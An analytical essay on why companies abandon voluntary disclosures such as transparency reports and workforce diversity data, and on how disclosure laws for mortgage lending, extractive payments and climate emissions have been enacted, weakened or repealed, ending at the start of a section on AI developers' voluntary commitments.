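Companies rarely announce that they have stopped publishing something. They miss an edition or leave an old one online, and outsiders may take years to notice. Companies usually stop because the people behind the report leave, new owners or managers take over, publishing becomes a legal or political risk, rivals don't follow, or nobody notices the gap. Technology companies' transparency reports provide examples of most of these causes. Workforce diversity data show how quickly companies stop when the political risk rises.

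### Transparency reports and the Snowden wave

A transparency report tells the public how often governments ask a company for its users' data or for the removal of content. Google published the first in April 2010, with request counts by country (Google, 2010). Campaigners had been asking companies for such figures for years, according to the ACLU's *Google Announces New Tool To Track Information Requests From Governments*. Few companies copied Google at first. Two technology companies published such reports in 2012, according to *Mixed traditions* (Ballard and Parsons, 2022).

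In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents that revealed mass surveillance. Customers suspected technology companies of helping, so the companies had a strong reason to show how many government requests for user data they received. Within two years almost every large US consumer technology company and the largest telecoms companies had published a report on these requests, according to Nextgov's *Tech Companies Are Quietly Phasing Out a Major Privacy Safeguard* (2019). The article found no household name that had started publishing one since early 2016.

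Many companies that started publishing transparency reports did not continue. *Going dark*, a 2019 review by Access Now, a digital-rights group that indexes the reports, found that only 12 of 70 companies had published one every year since their first. A single missed year was enough to fail this test, but some gaps were long. eBay, for example, seems to have published its last report in 2013.

### Gaps that nobody notices

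Readers can now find eBay's last report only on the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves copies of web pages. The archive's own last report covered 2015, and its founder told Nextgov that it had not compiled the figures for "lack of time". Since even an organisation that exists to preserve records let its own report lapse, many other reports probably stopped because employees were busy and nobody complained, rather than because companies had something to hide.

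Few customers were likely to complain. Mary Stone Ross, who helped draft California's consumer privacy law, admitted that she gave the reports "very little" attention in her own shopping. Companies can also drop part of a report without much risk. Amazon's 2018 report listed zero court orders to remove users' content, and its two reports in 2019 left that line out. Someone who read only the 2019 reports would not know that anything was missing.

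Some companies stop disclosing because their reports are too elaborate to repeat. British law forbids telecoms companies to publish figures on interception warrants, so they described the law instead. In 2016 Vodafone published a 147-page guide to the laws of the countries where it operated. Those laws change slowly, so a yearly edition would contain little new. Ballard and Parsons found in 2020 that Vodafone had not published its main disclosure statement since 2015 and that BT had left a four-year gap. By contrast, Telefónica, which owned the British network O2, reported figures that change every year and published regularly.

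It is less clear that companies stop because their rivals stay silent. In Canada, Rogers, Telus and TekSavvy began reporting regularly in 2014 or 2015 and carried on even though most of their competitors did not follow. Bell Canada, one of the largest, refused to publish a report at all. Ballard and Parsons think the quality of Canadian reports depends mainly on advocates inside each company. Rivals' silence probably does more to keep disclosure from spreading to other companies than to end it where it already exists.

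### New owners and lost sponsors

A report that depends on its advocates is vulnerable when someone else takes charge. Charter Communications bought Time Warner Cable in 2016, stopped its reports, which had covered 15 million customers for about two years, and removed the old ones from its website. In the same year Frontier Communications took over some 2.2 million broadband accounts from Verizon. Verizon published reports, but Frontier had published none of its own by late 2019. Neither buyer had promised to report, and the campaigners who had won the original promises had no agreement to enforce.

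Twitter, the best-known case, published a report every six months and sued the US government for the right to publish more detail. According to Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s ExTwitter Regularly Caves To Censorship Demands*, the last of these reports came out in July 2022 and covered the second half of 2021. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, later renamed it X and dismissed more than half of its staff. The company changed owners and lost the people who compiled the figures so close together that outsiders can't separate the effects.

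X published its next full report in September 2024, covering the first half of that year. Digiday noted that the report had no data for the gap. X also removed all the reports it had published since 2011, according to Access Now's *Transparency Reporting Index 2025*. The new report showed nearly 5.3 million account suspensions in six months, compared with 1.6 million in the first half of 2022, according to ABC News' *X releases its first transparency report since Elon Musk's takeover*. X has resumed publication, but its reports fail the test of comparable form because, without the years in between, readers can't tell whether abuse grew, enforcement became stricter or X changed how it counted.

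At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, the employees who backed voluntary disclosure left before it stopped. Meta's tool CrowdTangle let researchers and journalists see which public posts were spreading, and reporters used it to show that right-wing commentators often drew the most engagement on Facebook. Meta responded with a Widely Viewed Content Report, which ranks content by how many people see it. Management also raised concerns about CrowdTangle, and most of its team had to leave in 2021, according to Social Media Today.

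CrowdTangle ran for three more years without them. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would close the tool on 14 August, less than three months before the US presidential election. *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* (Ortutay, 2024) reported that researchers and journalists pleaded with the company to keep it. The European Commission criticised the timing, but Meta closed the tool on schedule. Tens of thousands of people had used CrowdTangle. Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* reported that only "several hundred" researchers had access to its replacement, the Meta Content Library. Most journalists could not apply for access.

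Meta still publishes the Widely Viewed Content Report, which uses a measure Meta chose, but it has shut down CrowdTangle, the tool that let outsiders choose their own measures.

### What the Digital Services Act changed

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, took away much of this choice. Online platforms must now publish reports on the content they remove. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year, give qualified researchers access to public data, and pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. These platforms choose their own auditors, as the certified chemical companies did, but they must publish the results, and a regulator can act on them.

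CAAD's *Meta sunsets Crowdtangle* reports that CrowdTangle was the model for the rule on researchers' access, which some people called "the Crowdtangle provision". Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) says the company designed the replacement library partly to meet new regulatory requirements. The law requires less than CrowdTangle offered, since it gives journalists outside research organisations no clear right to the data. The law may therefore have made the closure easier to defend, although Meta had broken up the CrowdTangle team before the law existed.

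The act also changed the form of the reports. At first each company designed its own, which made comparison hard, but since early 2026 companies have had to use a common template. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published its first report on the template on 27 February 2026 and planned a fuller one in its own format for the spring, with data that the law doesn't require (*2025 Transparency Reports*, 2026). But Mozilla had also been reporting more often than the legal minimum, and in response to the act it went from two reports a year to one.

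On 5 December 2025, more than two years after the duties began to apply to the largest platforms, the Commission issued its first fine, €120 million against X. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the Commission's findings that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and that its public database of advertisements was unreliable and not transparent enough. The Commission also found that X had not given researchers the access the law requires. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (European Audiovisual Observatory) reports that X had 60 working days to explain what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to fix the other two problems. Both deadlines fell in the first half of 2026.

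X kept filing legally required reports while its voluntary series lapsed. Its *TERREG Report 2025* is the fourth yearly report under an EU regulation on terrorist content, and X was still publishing a monthly report under Indian rules in late 2025. Both kinds of reporting were subject to the same owner and staff cuts, so the legal duty is the most likely reason for the difference, although the required reports are also narrower and easier to compile.

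### Workforce data: when publishing becomes a risk

Technology companies were also reluctant to publish diversity figures at first. In 2011 Facebook and Amazon were among 20 that refused to give CNN the racial and gender make-up of their workforces, according to Gazetteer SF. Google published its figures in May 2014, Facebook followed a month later, and Amazon was one of the last to do so.

These reports let each company choose its own categories. Investors wanted the EEO-1, the standard form that large US employers filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The law bars the EEOC from releasing individual companies' forms, so investors had to ask the companies. Members of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of religious and other investors, filed their first proposals in 1974 at General Motors, IBM and others, according to ICCR's *Investors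 Strongly Oppose EEOC Plan to Rescind EEO-1 & Other Workforce Data* (2026). They made little headway over the next 45 years. In May 2020, a police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, in Minneapolis, and companies came under pressure to show what they were doing about race. *Board & Workplace Diversity* (Morrison, 2026) gives the share of companies that published the form before and after the murder.

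| Share publishing the EEO-1 form | S&P 100 | S&P 500 | Russell 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| 2022 | 95% | 66% | 39% |
| 2024 | 94% | 79% | 49% |
| 2025 | 62% | 57% | 36% |

The Conference Board, a business research group, counted differently but found a similar drop. *Federal civil rights agency votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting rule* (Savage and Olson, 2026) reports that, by the group's count, 24 companies in the S&P 100 stopped publishing the form in 2025 and 60 continued. The decline continued into 2026. The *Workplace Equity Report* from As You Sow, a shareholder campaign group, shows that the number of Russell 1000 companies publishing the form fell from 450 to 358 in a year. The actual fall is probably larger, because As You Sow counts any form released in the last five years, including old ones that some companies have left on their websites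 and don't plan to update.

Political risk can explain why companies stopped publishing the form. The effort of compiling it can't, because they still had to fill it in for the government. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that pressed government contractors to drop their diversity programmes. Google, which sells cloud services to the government, abandoned its diversity hiring goals within weeks, according to Fortune (2025). The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, warned employers not to use the data to justify treating workers differently by race or sex. When Gazetteer SF asked Meta about future reports, a spokesperson said it "all depends on the legal & policy landscape".

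The EEOC already had the forms, so companies that stopped publishing them were more likely worried about activists, politicians and private plaintiffs, who could see only the forms that companies published.

In the model of disclosure under pressure, a moderate rise in risk can produce a large fall in disclosure. Companies with a record below 2(c − s) stay silent, where c is the cost of disclosing and s is the penalty for silence. With c = 20 and s = 17, the threshold is 6 and 94% publish, as in the S&P 100 in 2024. If political risk raises c to 30 and weaker investor pressure lowers s to 11, the threshold becomes 38 and 62% publish, as in 2025. Other values of c and s with the same gaps would fit equally well. Each company that stops publishing also makes silence look more normal for the rest.

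The model also predicts that the companies with the worst records stay silent. As You Sow (2026) obtained forms through a freedom-of-information request and found that most companies that don't publish have less diverse management than those that do. But the model assumes everyone agrees on what a good record is. Since 2025, an investor might welcome a rising share of Black managers while a federal official treats it as a sign of illegal preferences, so a company with a record that investors would welcome also has a reason to stay silent.

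In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2 to 1 to stop collecting the form, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). ICCR has asked companies to keep publishing in the same categories, but any that continue will be free to change the categories.

### A report that survived without a law

Reports on government requests have fared much better across the industry, despite gaps at individual companies. The Global Network Initiative's *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice* (2026) describes them as standard practice among technology companies, many of which still publish them voluntarily. The initiative has reason to describe these companies favorably because some of them are members, but long unbroken series of reports support its account. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, publishes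 its report twice a year, and its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) announced the 25th edition.

Transparency reports on government demands for user data lasted partly because many companies published them, so a missing one looked odd. Outside groups such as Access Now and Ranking Digital Rights also tracked them. The reports carried little political risk because the figures concern what governments demanded. A company that receives many demands looks like a target of surveillance, and surveillance has critics in both American parties.

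The first two don't seem to be enough without the third. The Human Rights Campaign, a US gay and transgender rights group, scores companies on their policies towards LGBTQ+ workers. 377 of the Fortune 500 took part in its 2025 index, and 131 did a year later, according to People of Color in Tech (2026). Fox Business' *DEI disclosure participation plummets among major companies as corporate pullback continues* reports the campaign's finding that companies that took part in both years had kept or expanded their policies, but that finding doesn't cover the companies that left. Political-spending disclosure, which also has an index and many participants, kept growing in 2025. AI developers' transparency scores fell that year even though researchers publish an index of them. An index makes a gap in disclosure visible, but the company still decides whether that is worse than publishing.

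Indexes also lapse. Access Now did not update its index between 2016 and 2019, when many companies stopped reporting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital-rights group, graded companies for years in a campaign called Who Has Your Back, but no longer does. Companies that still report regularly also need monitoring. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta postponed its figures on government requests for the second half of 2025 to its next round of reports. Meta also plans to use AI to measure how much rule-breaking content people see, so if the next figure is lower, someone will have to check whether the amount of such content fell or the method changed.

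## How disclosure becomes law, and how such laws are undone

Campaigners who have won voluntary reports often go on to ask for a law, because a law can keep the reports going when a company's owners or the political climate change. The voluntary reports may weaken their case, because legislators may decide they don't need to act if most companies already publish something. But the reports can also help by showing legislators that companies have the information and what a standard form might look like.

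### Heading off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how companies prevent a law by acting first. They studied pollution, but much of the argument applies to disclosure. An industry decides how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes money and effort because people must learn how the pollution affects them, agree on a demand and lobby for it. If they campaign, the companies lobby against them, and how strict the law is depends on how hard each side lobbies.

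A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a campaign would cost the public 22 and win a law requiring 40 units of pollution cuts, each worth 1 to the public. Voluntary cuts weaken the law, but by less than their own size. For every 10 units that companies have already cut, say, the law requires 6 fewer, so the total still rises by 4. If companies voluntarily cut V units, the public gets V by staying at home and 40 + 0.4V − 22 by campaigning. It stays at home if

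V ≥ 40 + 0.4V − 22, so V ≥ 30

Companies can therefore prevent the law by cutting 30 units. They avoid cutting the other 10 and spend nothing on lobbying. The public also does better, with 30 units instead of the 18 a law would have left it after the cost of the campaign.

Companies will cut voluntarily to prevent a law only if campaigning is neither too cheap nor too expensive. If a campaign costs the public 40 or more, nobody will start one, so companies don't need to cut. If it costs less than 16, companies would have to cut more than 40 units to prevent the law, so they wait for it instead. Cheaper campaigning can therefore hurt the public. If a campaign costs 15, the public wins the law and is left with 25, less than the 30 it gets when a campaign costs 22. For this reason, Maxwell and colleagues question whether governments should pay for consumer groups to take part in politics.

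The argument holds only if companies cannot take back what they volunteered, as when they have built a cleaner process into the factory. A company can much more easily stop publishing a report. If there is an even chance that companies will drop the voluntary programme after the campaigners disband, the 30 is worth only 15 on average, and the public would have done better to insist on the law.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on 17 toxic chemicals, using figures from the Toxics Release Inventory. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 without regulation of those chemicals. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, even after allowing for the possibility that pollution makes people join. This is consistent with companies responding to the threat of a law. But states with many conservationists probably also have stricter inspectors and more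 critical newspapers. Companies had also estimated many of the figures themselves.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) provide more direct evidence on how voluntary action affects demand for a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, they asked voters, environmental activists and government officials how much they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary programme and asked again. The descriptions varied in whether companies would use 70% or 30% recycled plastic, and whether all or half of the industry took part.

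Even modest programmes reduced support for the strict rules in all three groups. In simulations based on the answers (Malhotra 2019), supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases if companies did nothing, 16% if the whole industry made the weak promise, and 4% if it made the strong one. The weak promise achieved most of what the strong one did if everyone joined, but programmes with limited participation did much less. In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues reported an effect only when nearly all companies took part.

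The people in these experiments read a short description, and no campaigner told them that 30% was a feeble target. Real campaigners would, which would presumably weaken the effect. The experiments also measured opinions, and many popular rules never become law.

Voluntary action may delay a law without preventing it. In the formal model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017), the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. If no regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to avoid or end boycotts, which benefits activists. When a regulator is active, companies also regulate themselves to forestall public regulation, and the advantage shifts towards them.

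Opposition in Congress was the main obstacle to a federal rule requiring companies to disclose their political spending. From late 2015, Congress used spending bills to bar the SEC from writing one. Hundreds of large US companies now publish some of their political spending, though no federal law requires it. These voluntary reports may have made the opposition easier to sustain, but it would be hard to show that they caused it.

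### Preparing the way for a law

Voluntary disclosure can also make a law more likely. Industries often tell legislators that they don't have the information or that collecting it would cost too much, which is harder to argue once several companies publish it every year. A voluntary scheme also provides definitions and a reporting form, so officials don't have to invent their own.

Companies that already disclose may want a law too, because it would impose the same costs on their rivals. In 2001 BP announced that it would publish what it paid Angola's government for oil. Angola's state oil company threatened to end BP's contracts, and other big oil companies did not follow BP. Angola could not easily have expelled all of them if a law had made them all publish. More recently Apple, Microsoft and Salesforce, which already reported their emissions, supported California's bill to require large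 companies to report theirs.

Whether voluntary disclosure prevents a law or helps bring one about probably depends on how much of the industry takes part. If half the companies disclose, experiments suggest that the public still wants a law. The companies that disclose also have a reason to want one. If nearly all disclose, both pressures weaken. For instance, almost all of the S&P 100 were publishing the EEO-1 workforce form in 2024, but no law followed, and many had stopped a year later.

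### Mortgage lending

Redlining meant refusing mortgages in certain neighbourhoods, often Black or racially mixed ones, however good the applicant's credit. In the early 1970s neighbourhood groups in Chicago accused local banks of taking residents' savings and lending the money in the suburbs. Gale Cincotta, an organiser from the city's Austin district, helped turn these groups into a national network, National People's Action. The groups needed the banks' records to prove their case, so they demanded them. In 1974 Chicago began requiring banks that held the city's money to disclose where they lent.

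The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act followed quickly, and President Ford signed it on 31 December 1975. It required lenders to report the number and value of their mortgages by census tract, an area of a few thousand people. The first reports came out in 1976. Congress wrote the act to expire after a few years, extended it, and made it permanent in the late 1980s.

The data became much more useful after the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 required regulators to consider how well a bank served its local neighbourhoods when it applied to merge or open a branch. Neighbourhood groups could then use a bank's own figures to object to a merger. Because delay is expensive, many banks settled by promising more loans in the areas they had neglected.

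The early reports showed where banks lent but not whom they turned away. In 1988 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used them to show that banks made about five times as many home loans in white neighbourhoods as in Black ones with similar incomes. The next year Congress required lenders to report the race, sex and income of each applicant, and whether they had approved the loan. The Justice Department investigated a large Atlanta lender, Decatur Federal, and in 1992 reached a $1 million settlement in its first case of this kind.

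The data left out credit histories and debts, so lenders objected that a higher refusal rate for Black applicants did not prove discrimination. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston therefore collected this information from lenders in its area. In 1992 its economists reported that minority applicants with the same financial and property characteristics as white applicants would still have a refusal rate of 17%, compared with 11% for whites. Critics found errors in the study's data and disputed the size of the difference. But the published refusal rates had prompted the study, and without them the two sides would have had little to argue about. The published data are most useful for deciding whom to investigate.

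The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now runs the scheme. In December 2025 the CFPB (2025) moved to renew the data collection, which it estimated would take the 136 lenders in its count about 1.5 million hours a year, or roughly 11,000 hours each. Those are presumably large lenders, since thousands of others also report. In 2018 Congress exempted many smaller lenders from reporting some of the newer items. The CFPB also exempts banks with assets of $59 million or less from collecting data in 2026, and that threshold rises with inflation.

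A similar rule for small-business loans has fared much worse. Congress ordered it in 2010, but the bureau did not finish writing it until 2023. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*, the bureau cut it back in May 2026, and lenders need not comply until January 2028. The bureau presents the narrower rule as a first step, to be widened over decades as the mortgage rule was. That may happen, but the mortgage rule grew in good part because users kept finding that they needed more data, and the small-business rule so far has no users.

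### Oil and mining payments

Oil and mining companies pay governments large sums in taxes, royalties and licence fees. In some poor countries officials steal much of this money, and citizens can't tell because neither side publishes the amounts. In 1999 Global Witness accused international oil companies of complicity in the plunder of Angola's oil wealth during its civil war. After Angola's threat to BP showed the risk of a company publishing alone, Global Witness and other groups launched Publish What You Pay in 2002. The coalition wanted stock-market regulators to make every listed company publish its payments.

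Governments first offered a voluntary scheme, the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which Britain announced later that year. In countries that sign up, companies report what they pay, the government reports what it receives, and an independent administrator compares the two. This is a good outside check, but a government with much to hide can choose not to join.

Publish What You Pay got its law in section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act, in 2010. It instructed the SEC to make listed companies report their payments to governments, project by project. Carrying out that instruction took three attempts:

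- The SEC adopted a rule in August 2012. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, sued, and in July 2013 a federal judge threw the rule out. He held that the SEC had wrongly believed the law required it to publish each company's report, and that it had not justified refusing exemptions for countries that forbid disclosure.
- Oxfam sued the SEC over the delay that followed, and the agency adopted a second rule in June 2016. In February 2017 Congress cancelled it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber strike down a recent rule if the president agrees. The act also forbids the agency to issue another in substantially the same form.
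- The SEC adopted a third rule in December 2020. It lets a company combine all its projects of one type within a state or province, and exempts smaller companies. The first reports were due in 2024, fourteen years after the law.

The campaign did better abroad. The European Union passed its own law in 2013, modelled on the earlier American one, and Norway and Canada also adopted laws. The EU version requires companies to report separately for each project, generally defined by its contract or licence, and covers large unlisted companies as well as listed ones. British companies began reporting for 2015. Americans can therefore read detailed figures from BP and Shell but not from some of their US competitors.

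*The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment Policies Abroad* (Thomas Rauter, 2020) compares companies that had to publish their payments to host governments with competitors that did not. The disclosing companies paid those governments more, invested less and won fewer licences. The effects were stronger for companies that faced more public pressure.

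Higher payments suggest that some companies had been getting deals they would have found embarrassing to defend in public. Citizens may not have benefited, since a government can waste the extra money. The loss of licences supports the companies' complaint that a law binding only some of them shifts business to the rest. Oil executives have used this to argue against disclosure laws, but it is equally an argument for extending them to more companies.

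### Climate disclosure

Climate disclosure began with CDP, which sent its first questionnaire on emissions to the world's largest companies in 2002 on behalf of investors. The answers were hard to connect to a company's accounts, so in 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, set up a task force under Michael Bloomberg to design a better framework. Its 2017 recommendations listed eleven disclosures on governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Thousands of organisations endorsed them. In 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board, created by the foundation that oversees international accounting standards, turned them into a formal standard. Australia based its mandatory climate reports, which began in 2025, on that standard.

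Companies measure their emissions in three categories. Scope 1 covers what a company emits itself, for example from its boilers and lorries. Scope 2 covers the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else connected with its products, from suppliers' factories to customers' cars, and is usually the largest and the hardest to estimate.

Mandatory carbon reporting seems to reduce emissions somewhat. Britain began requiring listed companies to publish their emissions in 2013. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues found that these companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies, with no significant change in gross margins (*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, 2021). The emissions data came from the EU's carbon market, where independent verifiers check them, so companies could not have produced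 the result just by changing their reports. But the market covers only large installations in Europe, and companies may have moved polluting work elsewhere.

A similar fall followed an American rule that requires large emitters to report to the EPA. In a 2023 paper, *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Sorabh Tomar found that facilities cut emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. He thinks the data showed managers how their plants compared with similar ones. Yang, Muller and Liang found that power plants under the same rule reduced their emission rates by 7%. They also found that companies that owned plants too small to report shifted some emissions to them, so the real reduction was smaller than the reported one.

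### The SEC's climate rule

The SEC proposed its own climate rule in 2022 and received about 24,000 comments. It adopted the rule in March 2024 on a 3–2 party-line vote, after cutting some of the most contested parts (Gerut, 2024, *SEC chair drags climate rule across the finish line*). The final text ran to 886 pages and did not require companies to disclose Scope 3 emissions.

The rule never took effect. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) recounts that opponents sued in several courts and that the agency put the rule on hold within a month of adopting it. In March 2025, after the change of administration, the agency stopped defending the rule. The court of appeals declined to decide the case until the agency either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defence. On 29 May 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw the rule completely, and the Federal Register published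 the notice in June.

The SEC now says that it had no authority to adopt the climate rule, and that the rule's costs outweigh the value of the information to some investors. The agency's general powers cover information that investors need, and people can reasonably disagree about how far those powers extend. Congress never told the SEC to write a climate rule, so the agency is not required to replace this one. But section 1504 remained law after a judge and then Congress struck down the payment rules, so the SEC had to write new ones.

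Some users defended the rule. Managers of public pension funds told the agency they could not always get the information elsewhere (Chemnick 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). But they had never received a report under the rule, so they could not point to any decision it had changed.

### California's two laws

California passed its own laws in October 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The Ninth Circuit appeals court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Business groups,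 led by the US Chamber of Commerce, sued on free-speech grounds.

On 9 November 2026, one day before the first emissions reports were due, a divided appeal court allowed SB 253's Scope 1 and 2 reporting to proceed and blocked the rest of both laws while the case continues. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely, because the figures are facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors much as a product warning matters to shoppers. The judges added that the law did not make companies accept blame for their emissions or agree with the state's climate policy. In 2014, an appeal court had struck down the conflict-minerals label partly because the label required companies to make something like a confession.

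Scope 3 figures concern what other companies and customers do. The judges found them too weakly connected to the reporting company's own business to count as commercial speech, so they applied a much stricter test, which the reporting requirement probably fails. SB 261 probably fails it too, because it requires companies to predict future laws and lawsuits and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy.

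Voluntary disclosure helped both sides in this case. California's lawyers argued that the laws would standardise disclosures many companies already make, as Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports. But the judges counted voluntary reporting among the less burdensome alternatives the state could have used, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

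Results so far suggest that voluntary reporting is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. Filing became optional when the court suspended SB 261 in November 2025. Early in 2026 the state had received 120 risk reports, according to ESG Today's *California Sets August 2026 Deadline for First Corporate Climate Reports* (2026). That is about 4% of the companies covered. This figure understates how much companies disclose, because some of the others had published similar information in their annual or sustainability reports and some may have been waiting for the court, but it does show that few companies file with the state when they don't have to.

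The rest of SB 253 could still be struck down. A lower court must decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of the law, and if it can't, the whole law will probably be struck down. The first-year requirements are also deliberately weak. According to Miller Nash's *CARB Adopts Initial Regulations for SB 253 and SB 261* (2026), the state did not require a standard template or an outside check of the figures. Those are sensible concessions to companies that have never done this kind of reporting, but they will make the first reports hard to compare.

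### Europe's cutback

The EU went furthest and then retreated. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which took effect in January 2023, covered listed companies and large unlisted ones. Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* describes the large unlisted companies as those that met two of three tests: a balance sheet of €25 million, a turnover of €50 million and 250 employees. Officials expected about 50,000 companies to report on subjects from carbon to working conditions. The largest published their first reports in 2025.

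By then the European Commission had proposed to cut the law back over concerns about European competitiveness. Under the amended version, which took effect on 18 March 2026, a company must report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. The Commission's first proposal, which set a lower turnover threshold, would already have exempted about 80% of the companies covered. The amendment also dropped planned industry-specific standards and widened companies' right to withhold information, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. The industry standards would have done most to make the reports comparable.

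The remaining companies are the biggest, and probably account for much of the harm that investors care about. A bank deciding whether to lend to a medium-sized chemical company has lost more, because it must go back to sending its own questionnaire.

### The campaigns compared

The table below lists the first notable disclosure under each campaign, voluntary or not, and a major national or EU law that requires companies to publish this kind of information. Some disclosures began under an earlier state or city law.

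| Campaign | First disclosure | National or EU law | Years between | Outside check | Known user | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage lending | 1974, Chicago | 1975 | 1 | Bank examiners | Regulators, neighbourhood groups, reporters | In force |
| Toxic releases | Early 1980s, under local laws | 1986 | About 5 | Little, as companies estimate many figures | Investors, reporters | In force, with a growing list of chemicals |
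| Clinical trials | 2005, under the journals' rule | 2007 | 2 | Journals, outside trackers | Doctors, researchers | In force, rarely enforced |
| Oil and mining payments | 2001, BP's announcement | 2010 US, 2013 EU | 9 | Comparison with government receipts in some countries | Campaigners | EU law stronger than the US rule |
| Conflict minerals | Around 2010 | 2010 | 0 | Smelter audits | Some corporate buyers | Partly unenforced |
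| Supply-chain slavery | 2012, under California's law | 2015 UK | 3 | None | Campaign groups | In force, with no fines in the UK |
| Government demands for user data | 2010, Google | 2022 EU, mainly for content removal | 12 | Yearly audits of the largest platforms | Researchers, digital-rights groups | Mostly voluntary, EU law enforced |
| Carbon emissions | 2003, CDP's first results | 2013 UK | 10 | Varies by country | Investors | US rule abandoned, EU law cut, California's in court |
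| Political spending | Mid-2000s | None federal | – | An index scores what companies publish | Shareholders | Voluntary and growing up to 2025 |
| Workforce make-up | 2014, Google | None requiring publication | – | None | Investors | Falling sharply |
| Garment factory safety | 2013, Bangladesh Accord | None, but a binding contract | – | Independent engineers | Brands, unions | Under renegotiation |

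The cases in the table are too few and too different for statistics. The number of years between the first disclosure and the law predicts little about whether the law will last. Mortgage data disclosure became law after one year and has lasted for half a century. Conflict minerals disclosure also became law almost at once, but companies had no tested way of tracing the minerals.

### Why some laws lasted

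What happens after the law passes seems to matter more. Mortgage lenders published their first data within a year, and the toxics inventory produced its first figures within three. People were using the data, and companies had paid to set up its collection, before opponents could repeal either law. Opponents of the SEC's climate rule and of the payment rules attacked before any company had filed a report, when repeal would save companies the full cost and no one would lose data they were using. Reporting quickly was not enough to protect the European law. Legislators cut it back after the first companies had reported for only a year, too soon for banks or investors to depend on the reports.

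Some of the causation may run the other way. A law that powerful companies hate gets more lawsuits and more delays, so a slow start is partly a symptom of weak political support. But campaigners can still push for an earlier start, for example by asking for a small set of figures next year instead of a complete set in five years. The mortgage law started with loan totals by area and added applicants' race fourteen years later, after reporters and neighbourhood groups had shown what was missing.

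A disclosure law is also more likely to last if another decision depends on its data. A bank that wanted to merge had to answer for its lending record, which gave neighbourhood groups a reason to keep reading the reports and to defend the law. No approval depends on the statements companies file under Britain's modern slavery law, but that law has survived, probably because it requires so little that companies have no reason to fight it. Survival is therefore a poor measure of how well a disclosure law works, and so is the number of companies that file.

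The wording of a disclosure duty has mattered more in the United States since courts began to treat disclosure rules as compelled speech. The number of loans refused, pounds of benzene released and tonnes of carbon emitted are facts about a company's own conduct. Laws that went further, requiring companies to describe their moral position, predict the future or account for other people's conduct, have done badly in court. A rule limited to a company's own conduct may leave out the most important part of the harm, as it does for an oil company, most of whose emissions come from customers burning its fuel.

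Finally, whether a disclosure lasts depends partly on who can end it. A new majority at the SEC could abandon the climate rule on its own, and SEC staff could stop enforcing most of the conflict-minerals rule by issuing a statement. Ending the mortgage reports would take an act of Congress, although the bureau that runs them can exempt more lenders and collect less data. Users are more likely to notice a repeal in Congress than a higher reporting threshold, so a law with a loyal following would most probably shrink through higher thresholds.

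## What AI developers promised to publish and what they published

Between July 2023 and September 2026, the leading AI developers signed three sets of promises to governments. No statute enforced them, though laws in California and the European Union now require some of the same disclosures.

### Three rounds of promises

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight commitments. Most were about conduct, such as letting testers attack models to look for dangers and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. In the only general promise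 to publish, companies committed to report what their models can do, where they fall short, which uses suit them and how they did in safety tests.

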